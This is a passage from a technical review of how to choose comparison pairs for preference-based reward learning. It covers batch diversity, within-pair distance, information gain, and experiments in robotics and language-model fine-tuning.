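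A program can draw a random batch from this distribution, or it can look for the most probable batch by adding one pair at a time, as BatchBALD does, always taking the pair that raises the determinant most. In the example of seven pairs with $\sigma = 0.5$, the second method chooses speed 1, then height 1, then speed 3. It leaves out the fall because its score is low, and speed 2 because it is too close to speed 1.

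*Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) adds two refinements. The program can treat the labelled pairs as fixed members of the batch, which favours new pairs that differ from the labelled ones as well as from each other. It can also reserve part of each batch for a second process that scores every pair equally, so that some labels go to regions where the model's uncertainty may be wrongly low.

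D-optimal design is closely related and maximises the determinant of the information matrix. For a batch, this determinant equals that of a matrix whose entries are the inner products of the pairs' feature differences, scaled by the predicted noise, with 1 added to each diagonal entry. The inner product serves as the similarity. This also solves the problem of clip order, because reversing a pair does not change the determinant. But $d$ features give only $d$ independent directions to cover, whereas with the exponential similarity a batch can keep adding new kinds of pair however large it gets.

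### Batches of ten for simulated robots

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) introduced the first of these rules for preference learning in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They scored pairs by volume removal, the expected weight of the reward functions that an answer rules out. Using batches of ten, they compared taking the top-scoring pairs with medoids, boundary medoids and successive elimination. They proved that, with $b$ pairs per batch, both taking the top scores and successive elimination remove at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of what the best one-at-a-time strategy would remove, after $b\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many labels.

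We can conclude little about diversity from the guarantee. For batches of ten and a share of 95 per cent, it allows 30 times as many labels. The proof relies only on both rules keeping the single highest-scoring pair and assumes that the other nine contribute nothing, so a batch of that pair and nine copies of it would satisfy the same bound.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* compares six ways of building a batch on five simulated tasks: a robot arm reaching for an object, a car in traffic, a robot tossing an object into a basket, a spacecraft landing, and a swimming robot. For each task, the experimenters drew 100 random reward functions to serve as simulated users who never made mistakes. Each method used six batches of ten labels, or nine for the lander, whose six features made learning harder. The main measure was the cosine of the angle between the learned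 weights and the true ones, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The determinantal point process was significantly better than every other method on four tasks. Successive elimination came second overall and did best on the lander. Boundary medoids beat ordinary medoids on every task, and ordinary medoids beat the top scores on every task except the lander, where they were about equal. In an earlier run of the comparison, reported in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), successive elimination was also the best of the simpler rules. But ordinary medoids beat the top scores only on the tossing task in that run, so merely taking one pair per cluster is not a dependable improvement over taking the top scores.

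The sixth method used simulated annealing to search directly for the batch with the most joint information. Simulated annealing tries random changes, keeps every one that helps and sometimes accepts one that doesn't. The method had as much time as the slowest of the others, but successive elimination still beat it on four tasks and tied with it on the fifth. Although joint information is the better target in principle, a cruder rule can do better when the search runs out of time.

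The determinantal point process also learned faster than random selection over the first four minutes of computing, and the study attributes random selection's poor performance to redundant questions. Selecting a batch took roughly three or four seconds per pair. Constructing each question separately took 36 to 146 seconds on the four tasks where it was possible, a long wait for the person answering.

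These conditions favour comparing pairs by the distance between their feature differences. The true reward was exactly a weighted sum of three to six known features. With such a reward, the pool only has to cover the differences in features, so it could be made up of trajectories from random actions, even if none of them were any good. A neural network reward model trained alongside a policy has neither advantage.

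Ten people also answered 150 questions each on the driving and tossing tasks, in batches of ten selected by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for reasonable tossing. No participant answered randomly selected questions, so this experiment shows that the method works with human answers but not that it needs fewer of them than random selection.

### D-optimal design for language-model rewards

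Shen and colleagues tested whether the same ideas work on a language model's embeddings. Their score for a batch $C$ is

$$\left|\sum_{i \in C} \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\, v_i v_i^\top\right|$$

where $v_i$ is the difference between the two replies' last-layer numbers, $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability that the first reply wins, and the bars denote the determinant. A pair counts for more if its replies differ in a direction that the batch has not covered and its answer is hard to predict. A past-aware version adds the same sum for all earlier labels before taking the determinant.

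They first plotted the pairs each rule selects, using a made-up reward over points on a plane. Entropy selection paired points with nearly equal reward, so its comparisons followed the contour lines of the reward function. Selecting the largest predicted differences paired a few extreme points with many others. D-optimal selection also reused some points in many comparisons, but it spread the comparisons more widely and avoided pairs in which one point was clearly better. A varied batch can therefore contain the same trajectory several times, as long as it is compared with a different trajectory each time.

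The main experiment used embeddings from three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and prompts from two collections about helpful and harmless replies. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten replies each, sampled 20,000 candidate pairs, and selected 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 of them for an existing reward model to label. They then retrained a small network on all the labels so far and checked how well it ranked 500 new replies to each test prompt.

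The two D-optimal rules ranked replies better than the other rules and varied less over five runs. The others included entropy, BatchBALD, a core-set method and a determinant that ignored the predicted probabilities. Both D-optimal rules also did better with smaller batches, while the other rules showed no clear trend. Retraining took only minutes, so Shen and colleagues recommend small batches and frequent retraining. Even the smallest batch would use up much of a budget of a few hundred labels, though, and the result depends on embeddings that already capture what the annotators care about.

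The program does not search for the best batch directly. It calculates how much the determinant would change if one pair had slightly less weight while every other pair in the pool stayed in, and favours the pairs with the largest effect. Leaving out a common factor, and with $M$ for the same sum over the whole pool, the score of a pair is

$$\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\, v_i^\top M^{-1} v_i$$

This is fast, but it scores each pair on its own. Suppose a pool has 1,000 copies of a speed pair with $v = (2, 0)$ and 20 copies of a height pair with $v = (0, 1.5)$, all with even odds. Adding the identity matrix to $M$, as in the earlier two-feature example, gives each speed pair a score of 0.001 and each height pair 0.046. These scores correctly reflect that height pairs are rare in the pool, but a batch of the 20 highest-scoring pairs then contains only height pairs. Adding pairs to the batch one at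 a time and updating the matrix after each would divide the labels between the two kinds, but it would take more computation.

### Why coverage can matter more than information at first

Every score in the previous sections comes from the reward model, which is worst when the project has the fewest labels. Distances between known features or pretrained embeddings don't depend on the labels, so they work as well at the start of the project as at the end.

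Coverage also helps most when there are few labels. Suppose one kind of pair makes up 2 per cent of the pool. The chance of missing it entirely is 67 per cent with 20 random labels and below 2 per cent with 200. A rule that guarantees a label for every kind therefore gains much more over random selection when the budget is 20 than when it is 200. By 200 labels, most kinds have at least one, and it matters more which kinds the model still gets wrong.

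An experiment by Bıyık and colleagues fits this account, although it used classification rather than preferences. A small network had to learn which of 1,000 points lay between two curves, with 150 labels in total. One method spread the labels with a determinantal point process, without using the network. It beat both random selection and a method that took the most uncertain points plus some random ones. The uncertain points clustered around the parts of the boundary that the network had already found. Combining uncertainty with spread worked better still. On six real datasets, again with 150 labels, the combination was among the best methods on four, but no method was best on all six.

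### Typical examples first, unusual ones later

*Active Learning on a Budget* goes further and argues that a project with few labels should choose the opposite of what an uncertainty rule would choose. The theory divides the data into two regions, one easier to learn than the other. Let $p$ be the share of the data in the easy region, and let $E(x)$ be the error there after $x$ labels. In the hard region, $x$ labels achieve only what $\alpha x$ labels would in the easy one. With $m$ labels shared out in proportion, extra labels should go to the easy region as long as

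$$p\,\lvert E'(pm)\rvert > \alpha(1-p)\,\lvert E'(\alpha(1-p)m)\rvert$$

Each side is the drop in total error from one more label in that region. The paper's example has $E(x) = e^{-x}$, $p = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. At the start, a label in the easy region reduces the error 40 times as fast as one in the hard region. That advantage shrinks as the easy region becomes familiar, and it disappears when $m$ reaches about 4.7. If errors fell ten times as slowly, it would disappear at 47 labels. The threshold depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance, and the paper leaves open how to find it.

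The practical method, called TypiClust, treats common examples as easy ones:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled images, without any labels, so that similar images get similar representations.
2. Divide the images into as many clusters as there are existing labels plus places in the new batch.
3. Take the largest clusters that contain no labelled image.
4. From each of these, select the most typical image, meaning the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

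With one to ten labels per class in each round, TypiClust was clearly more accurate than random selection on several standard image collections. The other active methods, including uncertainty, BALD and core-set coverage, did no better than random selection and sometimes worse. On one collection with ten classes, ten labels chosen by TypiClust gave 93.2 per cent accuracy when the classifier also learned from the unlabelled images, about 39 points more than ten random labels. Choosing a random image from each cluster worked less well than choosing a typical one. Choosing typical images without clustering also worked less well, because the images all looked alike.

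Poor uncertainty estimates might explain why the other methods failed. To check, the researchers trained a network on the whole labelled collection and used its uncertainty to select images for a new network with few labels. This worked even worse than using the usual estimates. A fully trained network is uncertain about images that are hard for any network, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to what the new network has yet to learn. The result is therefore evidence against choosing hard examples early, but it does not show that exact epistemic scores would fail.

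The argument applies only partly to preference pairs. It is plausible that a reward model should learn common, clear distinctions, such as standing versus lying on the floor, before using labels on subtle differences between good hops. But a typical pair is often a near-tie. If software pairs trajectories at random, their feature differences are centred on zero. For example, if speeds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and its most likely value is zero. A search for typical pairs that uses feature differences directly would tend to select these near-ties.

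A better adaptation would be to cluster single segments, take the most typical one from each cluster and pair these segments with each other. Ten clusters would give 45 possible pairs, each comparing two common kinds of behaviour. No published experiment seems to have tested this with preference labels. The theory also assumes that labels in one region don't improve the model's predictions in the other, but a label about speed can change the predicted reward of every trajectory that moves.

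### DUO: relevance, uncertainty and variety together

The methods above choose from the pool they are given. DUO, by Feng and colleagues, also controls which trajectories enter the pool and combines three filters in every labelling round.

The first filter favours behaviour that the current policy might produce. For each stored trajectory, the program adds up the log probabilities that the current policy gives to the trajectory's actions. It converts each total to a number of standard deviations above or below the average, sets negative values to zero and draws trajectories in proportion to the result. Three trajectories at 2, 1 and −0.5 would have chances of two thirds, one third and zero. Hu and colleagues dealt with the same problem by keeping only recent trajectories, but this rule can also pick an old one that still resembles the current policy's behaviour.

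The program then cuts the trajectories into segments, pairs them at random and drops every pair for which three reward networks all favour the same segment. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the largest and smallest predicted probability and keeps the highest-ranked. The agreement check takes little compute but can remove useful pairs. If four members of a five-member ensemble predicted 0.01 and the fifth predicted 0.45, all five would favour the same segment and the check would drop the pair, even though its label would provide about 0.20 bits of information.

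To vary the pairs, the program applies k-means to the sequences of reward differences and sends annotators the pair nearest the centre of each cluster. It chooses the number of clusters with the elbow method, which stops adding clusters when another one would barely tighten the groups, so the number of labels varies from round to round. If the shortlist contains only a few kinds of pair, the annotators get a short batch and the rest of the budget is kept for later rounds.

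Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE and four methods built on it, using scripted labels and five runs per task. The budgets were 200 labels for the walker and the cheetah, 1,000 for the quadruped and between 400 and 10,000 for four robot-arm tasks. DUO had the best final result on five of the seven tasks. Hu and colleagues' method was slightly ahead on the cheetah. All methods reached a similar final level on the door-opening task, but DUO used only about 2,760 labels, while the others needed almost their whole budget.

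Some of this advantage came from timing. Short batches make the budget last longer, so DUO was still collecting labels after the policy's behaviour had improved. When the researchers gave the other methods a similarly long schedule on the quadruped, they all improved, though DUO stayed ahead. A project can space out its labels in the same way without using clustering.

Performance fell when the researchers removed any one of the three filters in the ablation tests. This supports combining the filters, but it doesn't show that reward-difference sequences are the best basis for the clusters, because the researchers didn't test another representation. DUO also kept most of its lead with scripted annotators that imitated human failings, but the method of Hu and colleagues did slightly better when the script simply gave wrong answers some of the time.

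In the smallest test with a human annotator, one person who already knew the task used 150 labels per method to try to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The robot trained with DUO did this in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand up. Only one robot was trained with each method, so the evaluations show that the behaviour was reliable once learned, but not how often another 150 labels would produce it.

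## How different the two trajectories in a pair should be

Pair selection has to account for within-pair distance, which is how much the two trajectories in a pair differ, as well as uncertainty and diversity. Two identical trajectories always have the same predicted reward, so any reward model gives a 0.5 probability that an annotator prefers the first. Entropy is highest at 0.5, so an entropy score ranks this pair first, even though the model can learn nothing from either answer. Choosing a diverse batch doesn't solve the problem, because it could contain ten pairs of identical trajectories, each showing a different behaviour.

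### The identical-pair trap

Volume removal, which scores a pair by the weight of the reward functions that an answer is expected to rule out, has the same flaw. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), proved this for questions with any number $K$ of trajectories. If $\bar p_k$ is the average predicted chance that the person picks trajectory $k$, the expected removal is

$$1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k^2$$

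The chances add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. The score therefore can't exceed $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.5 for a pair. A set of $K$ copies of the same trajectory always reaches that limit.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search for the best question, which usually stops at a local optimum. That local optimum can be more informative than the useless global one, so a more powerful search could produce worse questions.

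In practice, pairs that are almost identical cause more trouble than exact copies. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast someone wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. A robot using volume removal would ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A reliable answer would rule out half the range, but the person can't see the difference between the two speeds.

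Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing questions by information gain instead, the mutual information score described earlier. It gives identical trajectories the lowest possible score, zero. They compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, using 100 simulated users with randomly drawn reward functions. Information gain led to faster learning of the reward on all four tasks. The simulated users gave 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers on average with information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. Random selection led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, which means that volume removal itself caused much of the users' difficulty in answering.

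Fifteen people then answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method for each task, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart when answering information-gain questions, and they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. No one in the study answered randomly chosen questions.

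The same work lets the program subtract a penalty from each pair's score and stop asking when even the best pair scores below zero. Stopping is then the right choice because each new answer can only reduce what later questions are expected to add. One of the penalties was lower for pairs that differ mainly in a single feature. It starts from a constant, subtracts the largest feature difference and adds the second largest. If a pair differs by 2 in speed and 0.5 in height, its penalty is 1.5 below the constant, but if it differs by 2 and 1.8, its penalty is only 0.2 below. Pairs that differ mainly in one feature may be easier to interpret, but they give little information about how much speed is worth giving up for height.

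### Close in reward or close in features

Published recommendations conflict on how far apart the two trajectories should be once identical pairs are removed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) recommends near-ties, and *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports the best results from pairs with a small predicted gap. In contrast, *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports better results from pairs with large gaps in quality, and *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairs that people can judge easily.

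Some of the conflict disappears once closeness in reward is separated from closeness in features. When reward is a weighted sum of features, the information that a label gives about the weights is approximately

$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first trajectory and $d$ is the distance between the two trajectories' features. This is the size of the term that one label adds to the precision matrix in the earlier two-feature example. The first factor is largest when the predicted rewards are tied. The second is zero when the features are identical, whatever $p$ is.

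In the first five rows of the table, the reward difference grows one for one with feature distance. In the last row, the trajectories have a feature distance of 2 but the same predicted reward.

| Feature distance | Reward difference | Chance of the expected answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
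| 4 | 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |

In the first five rows, information rises with distance up to about 2.4, then falls as the answer becomes too predictable. If reward grew only half as fast with distance, the best distance would be 4.8, but the model's expected accuracy in predicting the answer there would still be 92 per cent. So when every available pair has one trajectory that is better all round, a pair whose answer is fairly predictable is a better choice than one whose answer is hard to predict.

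The last row is worth more than twice as much as any other row, and about 400 times as much as the first. Suppose one hop is faster by 1.4 and the other is higher by 1.4. The hops are about 2 apart, but a reward model that values speed and height equally predicts the same reward for both. The annotator's answer shows whether speed or height matters more, which affects how the model ranks other hops. If one hop were both faster and higher, the answer would mainly show how consistently the annotator picks the better hop.

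A predicted tie between two very different trajectories is useful to label only if the model is still uncertain about the trade-off between them. If it has already learned that the annotator values speed and height equally, the answer is just noise. The formula also relies on the model's current weights, which may be badly wrong after twenty labels. Mutual information addresses the first problem by comparing the predictions of several plausible sets of weights. They all predict 0.5 for two matching hops, but their predictions differ for the fast hop and the high one. Shen and colleagues' D-optimal rule also favours moderate differences.

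### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun instead want the reward model to predict the better member of every pair in the pool, so they only need the sign of each reward difference. If the model's confidence interval for a difference runs from 1 to 9, the sign is settled and the pair needs no further label. An interval from −0.5 to 0.7 is much narrower but leaves the sign unknown.

Their simpler method gives each pair the score

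$$D - \lvert\hat\Delta\rvert$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated reward difference and $D$ is how far the confidence interval extends on either side of it. The program picks the pair with the highest score, retrains after the answer and repeats. A score below zero means that the interval no longer contains zero.

Although Zhao and Jun describe their idea in terms of near-ties, this rule favours ties between trajectories with different features. It doesn't select near-copies, because $D$ shrinks as the two members' features get closer. Suppose the interval extends 1.5 times the distance between the features on either side. A tie between trajectories 0.1 apart then scores 0.15, while a tie between trajectories 2 apart scores 3. If the trajectories are 2 apart and the predicted reward difference is also 2, the score is 1.

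A short theorem shows how many labels this can save. Suppose each of $d$ pairs tests a different feature, and every feature has a weight of 1 except the last, which has a small weight $\epsilon$. A rule that only reduces the widest interval divides the labels almost evenly among the pairs and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The new rule stops selecting a pair once its sign is clear, so it needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these expressions are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

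Half of the 200 is for a feature that hardly affects reward. That makes sense if every pair must be ranked correctly, but not if the aim is to train a robot with a few hundred labels, because misranking two almost equally good hops does the policy little harm.

The test on real preferences used human comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, published by the AI company Anthropic. The program selected 50 pairs at a time and trained a linear reward model on a frozen language model's embeddings. Over 50 runs, the new rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other active rules. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled. Selecting the pairs with the smallest predicted reward difference improved accuracy slowly at first but eventually almost matched the new rule.

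Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the choices. The results favoured the new rule over every alternative, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

In an experiment with artificial data, selecting pairs only by the smallest predicted reward difference left fewer pairs settled than any other method, including random selection. The pool had 60 easy pairs that covered many directions in a 15-dimensional feature space, and 40 hard pairs that shared one direction apart from their small reward differences. Most of the labels went to the hard pairs, so the model learned little about the other directions.

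The two trajectories in each hard pair also had very similar features. The feature distance between them was 0.15, so by the formula above, a label on a hard pair gave at most 0.0056 units of information. A label on an easy pair, with a distance of 1, gave about 0.2. The experiment tested a more elaborate version of the new method and used up to 20,000 labels, so it shows why feature distance matters but not how large the effect would be with 200 labels.

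### What people can tell apart

The formula assumes that people always answer and that the Bradley–Terry model describes their mistakes. But a person may give up on a pair, which makes near-ties a worse use of the labelling budget. Kadokawa and colleagues call how easily someone can tell which of two trajectories is closer to the behaviour they want "preference discriminability". They calculate it as the difference between the two trajectories' distances from the target.

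Two robots can look very different and still have a discriminability of zero. In one task, a four-legged robot should walk with its body level and 45 centimetres above the ground. A robot at 61 centimetres and another at 29 centimetres are both 16 centimetres from the target, so neither is better and the discriminability is zero. If one robot were at 45 centimetres and the other were at 61 with its body tilted by 4 degrees, the discriminability would be 0.42.

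Five people judged the same 105 pairs of videos, with a video of the target behaviour shown above each pair. They could choose the left robot, the right robot or "can't decide". They couldn't decide on about 60 per cent of pairs at the lowest discriminability, but always chose a robot when discriminability was above 0.4. When they chose, they were right more than 80 per cent of the time at every level and always right above 0.3. When the differences were small, people therefore answered "can't decide" more often than they chose the wrong robot.

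A "can't decide" answer can still be useful. If the reward model hasn't learned the preferred height, a person's inability to choose between 29 and 61 centimetres is evidence that the target is about halfway between them. Kadokawa and colleagues leave these answers out of the reward model's training data and use them only to train a second network to predict which comparisons people can judge.

Bıyık and colleagues do use ties to learn the reward. They add an "about equal" option and a threshold $\delta$ for the smallest reward difference that a person notices. The chance of picking trajectory $A$ becomes

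$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\delta-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

The formula for $B$ is the same with the rewards swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With $\delta = 1$, as in their simulations, a person answers "about equal" 46 per cent of the time when the rewards are tied, 22 per cent when they differ by 2 and 4 per cent when they differ by 4. Adding this option improved learning with both information gain and volume removal. Under this model, it increases the information even for the far-apart tie in the table, from 1.00 to 1.15, because people make fewer mistakes when they don't have to guess.

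The full DAPPER system is meant to create pairs that are easier to judge. After each update of the reward model, it trains a new policy from scratch and compares it with earlier policies. The new policy gets a bonus for behaviour that the second network predicts people can distinguish from that of earlier policies. A script then labels the pairs and gives no preference when discriminability is below a threshold.

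With the threshold at 0.4, the system needed less than a third as many queries as a version without the bonus. A standard method that drew both trajectories from a single policy didn't reach the target within 2,000 queries. Another version, which gave the policy a bonus for raw feature distance from earlier policies, also produced enough pairs that the script could label, but learned more slowly than the full system. Making trajectories more different was therefore less effective than making one recognisably better.

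These savings depend partly on using a script that never returns a preference below the threshold. The five people sometimes did express one, and they were usually correct. The system also draws earlier policies with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha D}$, where $D$ is the predicted chance that people can judge the comparison. With the recommended setting of $\alpha = 0.001$, a policy with $D = 1$ is only 0.1 per cent more likely to be drawn than one with $D = 0$. The draws were almost uniform, so the gain must have come from how the system trained the policies. Higher values of $\alpha$ gave more pairs that could be judged, but Kadokawa and colleagues found that they made the selection too narrow.

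### Fine-tuning a language model directly on the labels

The remaining disagreement is about language models, where many projects don't train a separate reward model. They use direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the language model itself to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\rho)$, where

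$$\rho = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier copy and $\beta$ is a constant. The margin $\rho$ replaces the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. The slope is 0.5 for a pair with a margin of 0 and 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3, so the model learns little from a preference it already has.

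Yang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which gave 28 possible pairs. They compared three ways of choosing a pair: the smallest margin, the largest margin and random selection. Choosing the smallest margin consistently gave better results than random selection, and choosing the largest gave worse results. In a second test, they ranked pairs from different prompts and added them in order of increasing margin. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins, which raised the total from 15,000 to 20,000, made the model worse.

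The advantage lasted over three rounds. The model trained on small-margin pairs kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved at first and then declined. Collecting more of the labels in the early rounds worked about as well as spreading them evenly and better than saving them for later rounds.

All the labels came from another reward model, which can always pick one response. The trained model's predictions matched those labels for only 55 per cent of the smallest-margin pairs, compared with 63 per cent of the largest-margin pairs. People would probably find some of the small-margin pairs hard too, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every label as equally expensive.

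*ActiveUltraFeedback* seems to contradict this result. Its pool has responses from 30 open language models to each prompt, and a separate ensemble predicts their quality. DeltaUCB, one of its two new rules, picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in reward, which is the upper bound for one response minus the lower bound for the other. If the predicted rewards are 2 and 0, each give or take 0.5, the largest plausible gap is 3. If they are 1 and 0, each give or take 1.5, it is 4, so the rule picks the second pair even though its expected gap is smaller. The other rule, DRTS, draws two plausible reward functions at random and pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other.

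The table shows the improvement over the starting model. The fine-tuning column is the average of four tests covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general preference. The last column is the accuracy of a reward model trained separately on the same labels. The experimenters treat differences below 0.008 in the first column of results and 0.02 in the second as noise.

| Selection rule | Pair it selects | Model fine-tuned with DPO | Reward model |
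|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may both be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | A likely good response and a likely bad one | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's response and a small model's | +0.137 | +0.100 |

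Fine-tuning worked much better when the gap between the two responses was large. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two new rules did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. DPO makes the rejected response less likely, which helps when that response is clearly worse. When both are equally strong, the label that decides which one is rejected may reflect little more than noise.

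A large gap alone was not enough to train a good reward model. DeltaQwen always pairs the same two models and treats the larger one's response as preferred, so it needs no labels. It produced the best fine-tuned model but by far the worst reward model, perhaps because a reward model can learn the larger model's style instead of what makes a response good. Random selection produced reward models much closer in quality to those from the best rules. *ActiveUltraFeedback* interprets this as a sign that diversity matters more than the size of the gap when training a reward model.

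The two studies define the gap differently, which probably explains much of the conflict. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a large margin means that the language model already favours one response. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a separate ensemble estimates the gap in quality, and the language model may not have learned that preference yet. A pair can therefore have a large gap in quality and a small DPO margin, and both studies would favour labelling it. The pools also differ. Eight responses from one model are probably closer in quality than responses from 30 models of very different sizes. Neither study ran both rules on the same pool.

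The result also depends on the training algorithm. Random pairs did much better with two alternatives to DPO than with DPO itself, although they needed a large dataset. A language model scored every response in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, so the experiments don't show how much time people would save by comparing responses of clearly different quality.

### Multiplying uncertainty by distance

For a small project, the simplest way to use within-pair distance is to add it to the acquisition score. El Hasnaouy and colleagues did this in their study of a controller that has to bring three connected masses to rest. They score each pair by

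$$U \times (D_{\text{labelled}} + D_{\text{within}})$$

The uncertainty $U$ is $0.5 - \lvert p - 0.5\rvert$, which is highest for an even prediction. $D_{\text{labelled}}$ is the distance to the nearest pair that already has a label. To compare two pairs, the program matches their trajectories in both possible orders and keeps the smaller total, so the order of the trajectories within a pair doesn't matter. $D_{\text{within}}$ is the distance between the two trajectories in a pair, and it was included because results were generally poor with $D_{\text{labelled}}$ as the only distance.

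Suppose three pairs each have a labelled distance of 4. The first has identical members and an even prediction, so it scores $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. The second also has an even prediction, but its members are 6 apart, so it scores $0.5 \times (4 + 6) = 5$. The third has members 20 apart and a 95 per cent chance of the expected answer, so it scores only $0.05 \times (4 + 20) = 1.2$. The second pair rightly ranks first, but the identical pair still ranks above the third. The formula $p(1-p)d^2$ would put the identical pair last, with scores of 0, 1.5 and 0.95 for the three pairs. These scores use the distances 6 and 20 in place of $d^2$ because the study's distance is already a sum of squared differences in the masses' states and the control inputs.

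Adding the distances can therefore still select a pair of identical trajectories. If the identical pair had a labelled distance of 12, it would score 6 and rank first. Multiplying the two distances, or removing pairs below a minimum within-pair distance before scoring, would prevent this. The problem was less likely in the study's pool because its trajectories came from ten different controllers.

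The judge preferred the resulting 40-label controller to the one trained on 300 labels from 101 of 200 starting states. But the judge was a script, so it could always tell similar runs apart. The system was also small, and large differences between its trajectories probably affect how well the masses settle. On a robot like Hopper, the same distance measure would score two falls highly if they ended in different positions, even if an annotator would consider them equally bad.

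## Where active selection beat random selection and where it did not

With the same number of labels, active selection may beat random selection in how accurately the reward model predicts people's preferences, or in how well the policy trained on that model behaves. Neither guarantees the other. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, for example, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain preferences gave a reward model about as good as random selection did, but a clearly worse language model.

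A fair test changes only the rule that picks the pairs and keeps the pool, the reward model and the number of labels the same. Otherwise a system may do better because it explores better or trains its policy on more recent trajectories. Experiments that control for these differences have had mixed results.

### Early tests in robotics and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues ran the best-known early test. Their program drew many pairs of segments, had each reward model in an ensemble predict which segment would be preferred, and sent annotators the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They then replaced this rule with random selection and changed nothing else. They ran each robotics task five times, with 700 labels from a script per run, and each Atari game three times, with 5,500 labels from a script per run.

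On some tasks, the policy earned more true reward with random selection. Christiano and colleagues called their selection rule a crude approximation. They would have preferred to choose each pair by the expected value of the information from its label, but left that for future work.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, extended the approach by also giving the agent demonstrations of good play. They saw no gain from selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement rather than at random.

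### Uncertainty against coverage on a four-legged robot

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, report the strongest evidence against putting diversity first. B-Pref is a benchmark, a shared set of tasks and scripted annotators for comparing methods of preference-based reinforcement learning. To compare selection rules, Lee and colleagues trained Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, to walk. They used PEBBLE with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels, in sessions of 100 and 200, and ran each of these rules ten times:

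- random selection;
- disagreement, the variance among the predictions of an ensemble of reward models;
- entropy of a single model's prediction;
- coverage, using the greedy k-centre rule;
- two hybrids, which make a shortlist by disagreement or entropy and then choose from it by coverage.

Each method's score was the robot's true return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over the middle half of the ten runs. Selecting pairs by disagreement or entropy produced the best policies. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute, and the hybrids did worse than the pure uncertainty rules.

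This result deserves weight because the study measured the policy's performance and used more runs than most. But the annotator was a script. Its basic form, called Oracle, always picks the segment with the higher true reward, however small the gap. This favours rules that select many near-ties, such as entropy.

Lee and colleagues also built less perfect scripts. One flips a tenth of its answers, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, and one skips pairs in which neither segment shows much of the desired behaviour. The one called Equal answers "tie" when the difference in true reward is below

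$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}}$$

where $H$ is the length of a segment, $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. The threshold is therefore a tenth of the reward that the current policy earns in an average segment.

Suppose a segment lasts 50 steps and an episode lasts 1,000. When the robot can barely move and earns 100 per episode, an average segment earns 5 and the threshold is 0.5. When it walks well and earns 800, the threshold is 4. The script is therefore eight times as sensitive at the start of training, when most clips show the robot struggling on the floor, but a person is no better at seeing differences between clips at that stage.

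The test with Equal also weakens the objection that near-ties waste labels. The uncertainty rules received more ties than the other rules and still produced better policies. Ties can help train the reward model, but this script only reports a tie when the two rewards are close, while a person may also report one because the clips were confusing or because they had stopped paying attention.

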